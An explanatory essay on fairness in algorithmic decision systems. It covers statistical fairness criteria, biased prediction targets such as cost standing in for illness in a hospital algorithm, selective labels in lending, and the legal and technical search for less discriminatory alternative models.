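The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. It does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room, so Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, calibration is the only one his argument does not rule out as a requirement.

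Hedden's argument refutes the claim that violating a criterion is always unfair, because one counterexample is enough. It supports much weaker conclusions about lending, because race has affected people's schooling, wealth and credit records, whereas the rooms in his example had no effect on people's coins. Hedden acknowledges this difference and accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute contends that his argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the criteria he rejects might even be necessary for them.

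Calibration's special status is also open to question. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Calibration can also conflict with the common demand that a model ignore group membership. In the diabetes study, a model without race underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients, so its nominal threshold of 1.5% was in effect 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. When the two conflict, Hedden would keep calibration and let the model use group membership.

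Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness. In her view, predictive parity concerns what to believe about someone with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how to act. She focuses on the balance between the two kinds of error, because it is suspicious if one group gets the benefit of the doubt and another does not. The invented lender's false positive rate is four times its false negative rate in group A (40% against 10%) but half of it in group B (12.5% against 25%), so its mistakes tend to favour applicants in group A and hurt those in group B.

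Hellman treats this imbalance as a reason to suspect biased data or a model that compounds an earlier injustice, but not as proof of unfairness. That caution is justified. The lender's figures could come from the two-value score described above, which applies one standard to everybody, or from the double standard in the previous section, which required a 75% chance of repayment from group A and 85% from group B. Every criterion in the first table gives identical results for the fair lender and the discriminatory one. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that a test using only groups, predictions and outcomes cannot always distinguish situations that people would judge differently.

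Corbett-Davies and Goel reject all the popular criteria as design rules. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics if they help, and applying one threshold to everyone. On this view, the impossibility theorems matter little because they mostly show that several flawed criteria conflict with each other. The diabetes example supports this view, since every departure from the single threshold gave some patients worse care.

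Corbett-Davies and Goel's approach relies heavily on the quality of the estimates, however. If the lender knew nothing about the members of group B except their group's repayment rate, it would give all of them a score of 60%. Those scores would be calibrated, but a single threshold of 75% would reject all 1,000 members, including the 600 who would repay. This is an extreme version of what Blattner and Nelson found in American credit files, where scores predict less well for minority applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn against leaving out important inputs, but checking for calibration and a uniform threshold would not reveal the problem, whereas checking group B's true positive rate would, because it would be zero. Hardt and colleagues also favour equalised odds because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the applicants to the lender, which gives the lender a reason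 to collect better data.

Error rates are more useful for finding problems than for deciding what the model should do. A lender with a large gap in true positive rates between groups should find out whether it applies different standards, has less information about one group or faces a real difference in risk. Each cause needs a different response, and forcing the rates to match would not directly address any of them.

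### Fairness and accuracy

Any trade-off between fairness and accuracy is separate from the conflicts among fairness criteria. If a developer has already found the most accurate decision rule that the data allow, adding a fairness requirement cannot improve accuracy and may reduce it. The size of any loss depends on the criterion and the data.

The invented lender makes 1,640 correct decisions out of 2,000, or 82%, counting refusals of people who would default. Suppose it wants equal opportunity and has only the two-value score. The 500 people it rejected in group B all have the same score, so it has to approve 300 of them at random to reach a true positive rate of 90%. Of those 300, 90 would repay and 210 would default, so accuracy would fall to 76%.

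Suppose the lender obtains rent records showing that 100 of the 500 have a 90% chance of repaying. Approving those 100 also adds 90 good borrowers, but only 10 defaulters. The true positive rate is again 90% in both groups, predictive parity still holds, and accuracy rises to 86%. So the trade-off came from the lender's poor information about group B.

This distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction. Hardt and colleagues say that equalised odds becomes easier to achieve as predictions improve. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, proves that a model's score violates equalised odds and demographic parity more strongly as it approaches the best score its inputs allow. The second result concerns better training on existing inputs, whereas perfect predictions would require better inputs. The paper also finds that ordinary training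 tends to produce calibration without special effort, so calibration is a weak achievement for a developer to advertise.

In 2021 Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported negligible losses of accuracy when they reduced disparities in programmes for education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Those programmes selected a limited number of people for help, and people just below such a cut-off are often much like those just above it, so swapping some of them reduces accuracy very little. Later experiments by Hsu and colleagues had similar results while pursuing three fairness criteria at once. Neither result guarantees that the loss of accuracy would be small for a lender with a large difference in base rates between groups.

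Some newer work questions whether fairness criteria and accuracy are the right things to trade off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They prove that several popular fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that the college could improve on both counts, so it would do better to pursue the two goals directly. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias measure departures from profit maximisation, so they reflect the lender's interests more than those of disadvantaged groups. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare. Accuracy has a similar limitation because it treats refusing a good borrower and approving a defaulter as equally bad.

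### Choosing by the cost of each error

The costs of the two errors determine where the threshold should be, and they also help show which criterion matters most. Let C₁ be the harm of acting when the person does not have the outcome, and C₀ the harm of failing to act when she does. If r is the chance that she has it, acting is better when r × C₀ exceeds (1 − r) × C₁, which means

r > C₁ / (C₁ + C₀).

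This is a compact form of the rule in Corbett-Davies and Goel. It does not include group membership, so if the costs are the same for everyone, the threshold should be too.

The threshold for a high-risk label can be very sensitive to the costs assigned to errors. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. At 2.6, the threshold would be 28%, and at 15 it would be 6%. Choosing any threshold implies a ratio of costs, even if the developer calls the threshold neutral.

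If a lender loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it should require at least a 75% chance of repayment. That calculation covers only the lender's costs. A refused applicant who would have repaid may lose a home or a business, while the lender loses only its profit. Equal opportunity deserves the most weight here because true positive rates show a harm that the lender has little financial reason to notice. But a borrower who defaults also pays fees and damages her credit record. A lender should therefore check repayment rates among approved borrowers, so that it does not close a gap in true positive rates between groups by making loans that people cannot afford.

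Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a society might want different lending standards for different groups, for instance to improve the distribution of wealth over time. In the United States, though, explicitly setting different thresholds by race would be disparate treatment.

In triage, the threshold for testing should be low when the test is cheap and a missed illness is serious. If early treatment of diabetes is worth 50 times the cost of the blood test, doctors should screen anyone with a risk of at least 2%. The main danger is a missed patient, so a hospital should compare true positive rates across groups. It should also check calibration, which means that about 2% of the patients given a 2% risk have diabetes, whichever group they belong to. Equal false positive rates matter less, because an unnecessary blood test does little harm.

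If a hospital has only 100 places in a care programme and more patients who need one, the number of places sets the threshold, and giving a place to one patient denies it to another. The hospital has to decide whether to favour the patients at highest risk or those who would benefit most, and it cannot use a fairness criterion to make that choice.

A child protection agency can investigate a family needlessly or leave a child in danger. Both errors can harm the child, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. If an agency considered a missed case of abuse 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it would visit when the risk of abuse exceeded 5%. Removing a child from her parents by mistake is far worse than an unnecessary visit, so removal requires a much higher threshold and stronger evidence than a risk score can provide.

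Agencies should therefore report false positive and false negative rates for each group at each stage. Equal false positive rates deserve particular weight because false positives subject families who have done nothing wrong to intrusion, and a low threshold affects many more of these families. False negative rates are harder to measure because an agency that decides not to visit may never learn what happened to the child.

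## What the model is trained to predict

Error rates, predictive parity and calibration all compare a model's output with a recorded outcome. If the record is biased, a model can pass all these tests and still be unfair. Suppose the invented lender trains a new model to predict its underwriters' past decisions, and the model copies them perfectly. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity. It also repeats every unjustified refusal the underwriters made. Only demographic parity would show a gap, because it ignores the recorded outcome.

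A target can be faulty in three ways. It may measure the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness. It may measure the right thing more completely for one group than for another. Or it may be missing for everyone the organisation turned away.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

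The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but it was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in a given year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

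The score was roughly calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the score badly understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

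Both results hold because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare. They also point to Black patients' distrust of doctors and to doctors treating them worse.

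To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at that threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients marked for enrolment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance, so the result is a benchmark rather than a forecast.

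They then trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. Avoidable cost here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

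Changing the target nearly doubled the share of patients who were Black, although all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. Doctors had much less effect on the share. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The developer and the researchers began working on a version for general use.

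On 25 October 2019, the day the paper was published, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that its product Impact Pro was not discriminatory or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that they have since found the same fault with other partners, and that a wrong target is the most common cause of bias they meet. They were looking for this fault, so their experience is not a survey. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) addressed the same problem by searching models of similar accuracy for the least discriminatory choice of patients, but the Black patients selected were still sicker than the White ones.

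The same fault occurs outside medicine. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British welfare algorithm meant to detect fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions used inaccurate claims as the target, which counted honest mistakes along with fraud. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), when it ruled against a prison system that required guards to have a minimum height and weight. The prison system defended these as signs of strength, but it had not tested strength itself, and the rule excluded many women.

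### When records are fuller for one group

Hospitals record costs accurately, so the remedy for a model that predicts cost is to predict something else. That may not be enough if the better target is recorded unevenly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that people with poor access to care get fewer diagnoses than their health warrants, while heavy policing of poor neighbourhoods produces more recorded crime there. Critics of child-welfare models similarly worry that families who use public services generate more records. Inputs can also be recorded unevenly. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* found that under-recorded family history made a model without race underestimate Black participants' risk.

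Even the count of chronic conditions has this weakness, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients are diagnosed less often when equally ill, the real difference at equal scores was larger than one condition.

A hypothetical example shows how uneven recording affects a calibrated score. A hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and the groups are equally ill. Doctors record every case of serious need in group A but only half the cases in group B, whose members visit less often. A model learns to predict recorded need from inputs such as past visits, which reveal the difference between the groups.

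| Patients in each group | True chance of need | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 300 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 600 | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The score is calibrated against the records. In each group, 40% of the patients who score 40% have a recorded need. But the true share of these patients in need is 40% in group A and 80% in group B.

If the hospital offers a place to everyone who scores at least 40%, group A gets 400 places and group B gets 100. The programme reaches 200 of the 260 people in need in group A (77%) and 80 of the 260 in group B (31%). A tester using the hospital's records would also find true positive rates of 77% and 31%. The hospital could answer that group B has half as much recorded need and that its score is calibrated, and the tester could not refute this from the records.

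With complete records, the hospital would give the same 500 places to the 200 people with an 80% chance of need and to half of the 600 people with a 40% chance. Each group would get about 250 places. In this example, the programme would still reach 280 people in need after the correction.

### Outcomes missing for people who were refused

Lenders have no repayment records for applicants they refused, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The invented lender therefore could not calculate its true positive rates. Its files would show that 450 borrowers in group B repaid, but not how many of the 500 people it refused in that group would have repaid. The group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 47% (450 of 950), if all of them would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. For group A, the range is 78% to 100%.

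Reject inference is the credit industry's name for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest method fits a model to approved borrowers and applies it to everyone else. It relies on an assumption that statisticians call "missing at random":

P(approved | X, Y) = P(approved | X).

In words, among applicants with the same recorded details X, the lender was no more likely to approve those who would repay (Y = 1) than those who would not. This holds if the lender made every past decision using only a documented score. It fails if staff used information missing from the data, such as a court judgment for debt.

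Another method, reweighting, gives more influence to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants, but the invented lender approved nobody with its lower score, so it has none to reweight. A third method, "parcelling", lets the lender assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores. If it assumed that 20% of those refused in group B would repay, when the true figure is 30%, it would train its next model on that underestimate as if it were real repayment data.

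*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on a rare kind of data, small-loan records that included applicants whom a lender had approved at random. Reject inference improved the scoring models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation of a model was more useful, and using the corrected evaluation to set the approval rate raised estimated profit by about 8%. Testing these methods only on previously approved borrowers gave misleading results. The reported gains are in accuracy and profit, so they do not show how much reject inference would narrow a gap between groups.

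Blattner and Nelson judged refused mortgage applicants by their other debts, which were a better source than a lender's own files. More than 90% of applicants had another loan or a credit card, and the study counted them as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on one within two years. This assumes that people who struggle with a card or car loan would also struggle with a mortgage, and the two kinds of default were highly correlated among approved applicants. The study also used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their service to local communities, which gives some evidence on borrowers at the margin of approval.

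### Thin files and noisy scores

Refusing someone credit leads to selective labels and also denies that person a chance to build a credit record. Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. In their mortgage model, the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

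Noise hurts strong applicants even if the score is right on average. In a simplified version of the model, a lender's best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is

w × (her score) + (1 − w) × (her group's average), where w = V / (V + N).

V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group and N is the variance of the noise. Take two groups that both average 650, and an applicant from each who scores 750. If w is 0.8 in the first group, the lender's estimate is 730. Noise with 2.2 times the standard deviation lowers w to 0.45 in the second group, and the estimate drops to 695. With a cut-off of 700, only the first applicant gets a loan. (Weak applicants in the noisier group gain from the same arithmetic, but seldom enough to be approved.)

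Credit-file features explain half of the gap in predictive power. The other half is concentrated among people who have never defaulted. Adding payday-loan records did not reduce this unexplained half, which less stable incomes may partly explain. Blattner and Nelson inferred minority status from names and addresses, so mislabelled applicants may have made the measured gap less accurate.

### How a tester can find the fault

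Checking a model against its own target can't reveal that the target is wrong, so the tester has to start from the decision the model is used for. If a hospital is choosing patients for extra care, the tester should check whether patients from different groups with the same score have the same need for it. She should use several measures of need with different flaws, such as diagnoses, blood tests and hospital stays. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* automates part of this work with a statistic called AEquity. The statistic differed sharply between Black and White patients when high-risk patients were identified by predicted total cost, but not significantly when they were identified by chronic conditions.

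Coston proposes a formal test for cases where the true target cannot be observed. The tester names some acceptable outcomes, such as grades and later employment for a college applicant, and something the model should not be predicting, such as race. The model passes only if it predicts every acceptable outcome significantly better than the unwanted one. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, and the test covers only the unwanted targets that the tester names.

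Later outcomes are useful because they are often harder to miss than a diagnosis. A hospital can check how many of the patients it left out of the programme later arrived as emergencies. It has to interpret the outcomes of enrolled patients more carefully, because the programme may have kept them well.

Clinicians can also review a sample of full charts from each group without seeing the scores. At one medical centre, Obermeyer, Nissan and their colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then looked for those conditions in the records. The centre ranked arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which partly reflects the resources a patient is expected to use. The index identified critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. Chart review is slow and misses anything left out of the records.

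The most informative check for a lender is to approve some refused applicants at random. Suppose the invented lender does this for 100 of the 500 people it refused in group B, and 30 repay. The 95% interval for the repayment rate is about 21% to 39%, which narrows the range for the group's true positive rate from 47–100% to 70–81%. But the other 70 people now have a default on their records. If a default costs the lender three times what a good loan earns, its net loss equals the profit on 180 good loans. Using small loans and applicants just below the cut-off makes such trials cheaper, but the lender learns less about everyone else.

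### The objection that no clean target exists

All of these checks replace one imperfect measure with others. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that there is "no single, precise way" to measure health, and the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* notes that financial data contain no variable called "creditworthiness". Default is a close proxy for it, but also depends on the interest rate the lender charged and on whether the borrower later lost her job. A critic could say that the tester has only replaced the developer's preferred proxy with her own.

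Nobody can certify a target as unbiased, but that does little to justify using a particular bad one. Diagnoses, blood pressure and kidney tests have different flaws, yet among patients with the same cost-based score, they all showed Black patients to be sicker. A shared error could explain this only if it made Black patients look sicker on every measure, whereas poor access to care would tend to hide their illnesses.

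The objection is stronger once the obviously bad targets are ruled out. Avoidable cost and chronic conditions are both defensible targets for a care programme, but the Black share was 21.0% when the model predicted avoidable cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), which uses data from the same study to test new methods, combines both targets into its "ground-truth" benefit. More data would not settle which target is correct, because that depends on whether the hospital runs the programme mainly to prevent emergencies or to manage long-term illness.

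## Less discriminatory alternatives and ways to reduce bias

Even after a lender has chosen a target, it can usually build many models that predict it about equally well. These models make mistakes about different people, so they can produce different gaps between groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and it means a lender can sometimes narrow a disparity without predicting less accurately. It also affects the third step of the American disparate-impact test, because a claimant can look for a less discriminatory alternative by training more models.

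### Equal accuracy, different gaps

Suppose the invented lender's developers train a second model on the same data as the first.

| | Current model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved (repay) | 800 (720) | 760 (700) |
| Group B: approved (repay) | 500 (450) | 540 (470) |
| Both groups: approved (repay) | 1,300 (1,170) | 1,300 (1,170) |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 82% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.625 | 0.71 |

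Both models lend to 1,300 people, of whom 1,170 repay. A lender that looked only at accuracy or profit would have no reason to prefer either model and might choose the first by chance.

Models like these arise in ordinary development because developers make many choices that have no right answer, such as how to fill in missing values or which of two overlapping inputs to keep. Even the random numbers that start the training process can affect the result. Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, but they are more cautious about the size of the improvement. A model that makes few mistakes leaves little room to redistribute them, and nobody knows in advance which change will help most.

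### The search, step by step

A lender should first choose a performance measure and the largest drop it will accept. If it waits until it has seen the results, it can pick a tolerance that protects the current model. It also needs each applicant's recorded or estimated group membership, and should divide its past applications into one set for training models, one for comparing them and one to leave untouched until the end.

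The developers then train as many candidate models as they can. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by the non-profit research group Upturn and academic co-authors, draws on 35 interviews with people in American fair lending. Many described searching for alternatives after a test found a disparity, but their methods varied widely. A few described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Most searches stay within one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types as well.

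Next, the developers plot each candidate's accuracy against its adverse impact ratio. Suppose the invented lender will accept a loss of one percentage point and gets these results on its comparison set:

| Model | Accuracy | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 82.0% | 0.63 |
| P | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| Q | 81.5% | 0.74 |
| R | 81.3% | 0.70 |
| S | 79.0% | 0.85 |

R is worse than Q on both measures, so the lender can discard R. S has the smallest gap but loses three points of accuracy. That leaves P, which does better than the current model on both measures, and Q, which narrows the gap much more and stays within the tolerance.

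The lender now tests Q on the untouched set, where its ratio might fall to 0.71. Some drop is normal, because the lender picked Q for its high ratio on one set of applicants, and part of that result was luck. If Q's accuracy holds up and it does not create a new gap for another group, the lender adopts it.

Finally, the lender records what it tried, what it rejected and why it stopped. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats stopping as a statistical problem in which the developer gathers evidence that more searching is unlikely to bring a meaningful improvement. If candidate models differ only by random retraining, the chance that the next model will have a smaller gap than all n models before it is 1/(n + 1), so after 99 models it is 1%. This calculation does not cover improvements that might come from a new input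 or a different kind of model.

### How developers make the candidates

The simplest method is to remove or change a model's inputs. For example, gross income can understate how much money an elderly applicant has available, because some of her income may be tax-free, so a lender could count tax-free income at a higher value. Developers can also change what a model predicts. Black and colleagues cite tax-audit models whose disparities shrank when the models predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud. Changing a model's settings, such as the depth of its decision trees, takes the least effort, because developers already use software to find the most accurate settings and can add a disparity measure to that search.

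For all of these changes, the developers use group data only to compare finished models. The risk of disparate treatment is therefore low under *Ricci*, although the Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view.

Reweighing changes the influence of each past loan during training. In its standard form, a loan to a member of group g with outcome y gets the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

The weight for each combination of group and repayment outcome is how common it would be if group and repayment were unrelated, divided by how common it really is. Suppose the invented lender had outcomes for all 2,000 applicants. Its weights would be 0.875 for repayers in group A, 1.5 for defaulters in group A, 1.17 for repayers in group B and 0.75 for defaulters in group B. After weighting, each group counts as 700 repayers and 300 defaulters, so inputs that merely reveal the group are less useful to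 the model for predicting repayment. But the model's scores no longer match real repayment rates. It will tend to overestimate how likely applicants in group B are to repay, and the lender may approve loans that some of them cannot afford.

Other methods change the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises prediction error, and a developer can instead minimise

prediction error + μ × (gap between the groups),

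where a larger μ gives the gap more importance. Adversarial debiasing replaces the gap with a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's scores. The developer trains the first model to predict repayment while making the adversary's guesses as poor as possible.

Reweighing, fairness penalties and adversarial training all use group data during training but not when someone applies. Two applicants with the same details therefore get the same answer whatever their group, which is a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment. That defence may be incomplete, because the training itself treats people's records differently by group or aims for a particular group result. Black and colleagues, who strongly favour searching for less discriminatory alternatives, warn that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

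Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed leaving the model unchanged and changing how the lender uses its scores. For equal opportunity, the lender picks a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. Equalised odds is harder to achieve because one threshold per group may not equalise both error rates, so the lender may have to decide some cases by lottery. With the invented lender's two-value scores, the most accurate solution is to approve everyone with the high score in group B and 27% of those with the low score, and to refuse a random 9% of the high scorers in group A. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 82% and a false positive rate of 36%, but overall accuracy falls from 82% to 76%.

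A related method, reject-option adjustment, changes only decisions near the threshold and does so in favour of the disadvantaged group. These methods need to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision, so in American lending they are clearly disparate treatment. Lowering a single threshold shared by all applicants avoids this problem, but the lender then takes on riskier borrowers from every group.

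### What mitigation costs in practice

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several of these methods on 20,000 applications to a southern European digital lender, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. It measured accuracy by AUC (how often a score ranks a good borrower above a defaulter).

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
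|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With reweighing | 1.1 points lower | 0.85 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

No model used sensitive traits as inputs, but the logistic regression still approved creditworthy applicants from the disadvantaged group at a rate 16.5 percentage points lower than other creditworthy applicants. The neural network predicted better but had a wider approval gap. Reweighing then raised the ratio of the groups' approval rates to 0.85, above the four-fifths mark, and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. With that drop, if each defaulter is paired with a good borrower, the score ranks the defaulter as the safer of the two in about one more pair per hundred.

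The 1.1-point drop in AUC is small, and the model was still more accurate than the logistic regression after adversarial debiasing. But the results come from one lender, and AUC measures how well a model ranks all applicants, while a lender's profit depends mostly on those near its approval threshold. The drop could therefore reduce profit by almost nothing or by a lot.

### The argument for a duty to search

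Black and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to leave claimants to find a less discriminatory alternative to a lender's model. A rejected applicant has neither the lender's data nor its software, while the lender's developers routinely compare candidate models and could add a disparity measure to the comparison. They also question whether a lender can call its model "necessary" if it could easily have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. They would therefore make a reasonable search for alternatives part of the lender's defence at the second step, though claimants could still propose an alternative at the third.

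The proposed duty has some historical support, though the practical argument for it is stronger. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), an appeals court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose with less racial impact. The Supreme Court moved alternatives to a separate third step in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), but did not expressly reject the earlier approach. As late as 2006, in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.*, an appeals court treated the lack of other effective measures as part of the employer's burden. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and a 2013 federal housing rule both put the burden of showing an alternative on the claimant.

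Black and colleagues think a lender can eventually stop searching for less discriminatory alternatives. They say it should at least make any change that pays for itself, such as buying data that improves accuracy and reduces the disparity, and should use methods that independent research has shown to work. They also say it should spend more when the disparity is larger.

One objection is that the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). Black and colleagues reply that the constitutional clause in that case does not directly bind private companies, and that the Court condemned using race to decide about individual applicants, which choosing between models does not involve. Their reply answers the objection for a search that compares finished models, but it is less convincing for methods that include a racial target in training.

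The greater obstacle now is political. When Black and colleagues wrote, a CFPB official was calling rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives "a critical component" of fair-lending compliance. The CFPB has since ruled that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination, so the case for a duty to search in American lending now rests mainly on housing law and state law.

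### How much performance a lender should give up

Courts have given little guidance on how large a loss is acceptable. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, note that lending cases rarely reach the third step, partly because most enforcement actions settle first. Some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, but the federal housing department rejected that wording in 2013 as too strict. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB suggested replacements for a policy that let car dealers add to customers' interest rates, although each would have reduced the companies' revenue.

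Lenders have set their own rules for when an alternative model performs well enough. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three recurring ones: the alternative performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, its performance is within the current model's margin of error, or it still performs better than the lender's previous model.

The same drop in accuracy can reduce profit by very different amounts, depending on which errors the model makes. If a default costs three times what a good loan earns, the invented lender's profit equals the earnings from 1,170 − 3 × 130 = 780 good loans. A one-point drop in accuracy means 20 more mistakes. If all 20 are refusals of good borrowers, profit falls by 2.6%, but if all 20 are loans to defaulters, it falls by 7.7%. A lender should therefore set its tolerance in terms of profit, or limit each kind of error separately.

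### Finding the best alternative, or showing there is none

A lender may object that the groups' different base rates make some gap unavoidable. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when that is true. They score a model by U = TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight on approving defaulters, and prove that equal approval rates are possible without any loss if and only if the current model's U is no higher than

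U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (p₁ − p₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, p₁ and p₂ are the base rates, with group 1 having the higher one, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay. For the invented lender with λ = 1, U* is 1 − (1,000/1,400) × 0.2 = 0.86. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B. It could equalise the approval rates by refusing 200 good borrowers in group A, which also gives 0.86. The current model scores only 0.62, so base rates alone do not force it to have a gap.

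The theorem assumes that a lender can choose any individual, whereas a real model can only choose between people using its inputs. The theorem refutes the claim that no less discriminatory alternative could exist, but it does not show that anyone can find one.

Finding the best alternative can also take too much computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a better one exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They add that a lender with full information about its applicants could still get as close to the optimum as it liked. If the law ignores trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding the exact optimum is a weak reason not to search.

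A deeper problem arises in court, where both sides already know the data. A claimant could propose a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old records and everyone in its recent applications. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it is useless for deciding on future applicants. Flexible models can fit known data in much the same way, but less visibly. Laufer and colleagues therefore say that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to work on future applicants, which requires judgement about factors such as its complexity.

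Their experiments show that reductions in bias found when choosing a model may not hold on new data. They trained 10,000 variants of several models, repeatedly picked the variant with the smallest gap between groups out of 100, and tested it on data not used to choose it. On a large set of American income records, the chosen variants had gaps 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than an average variant's. Performance improved for random forest models but worsened significantly for logistic regression models. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, no improvement was statistically significant.

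The chosen model was often not the fairest of the 100 on the fresh data. For the German records, it was the fairest only about 1% of the time. A lender that searches honestly will therefore reject some models that later turn out to have smaller gaps. A court should not treat such a rejection alone as evidence of bad faith.

Gillis and colleagues search for the linear model, one that adds up weighted inputs, with the smallest disparity. The alternative must refuse no larger a share of good borrowers than the current model and approve no larger a share of defaulters. The second model at the start of this section would meet both conditions because it makes the same number of each kind of error. An exact search either finds a less discriminatory model that meets these conditions or proves that no such linear model exists for those data.

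Such a certificate is useful to a lender, but it does not cover other types of model or new inputs. The method also returns a single fixed model, whereas some earlier methods draw a model at random for each application, so a refused applicant could get a loan by applying several times. Hardt's lotteries have the same weakness.

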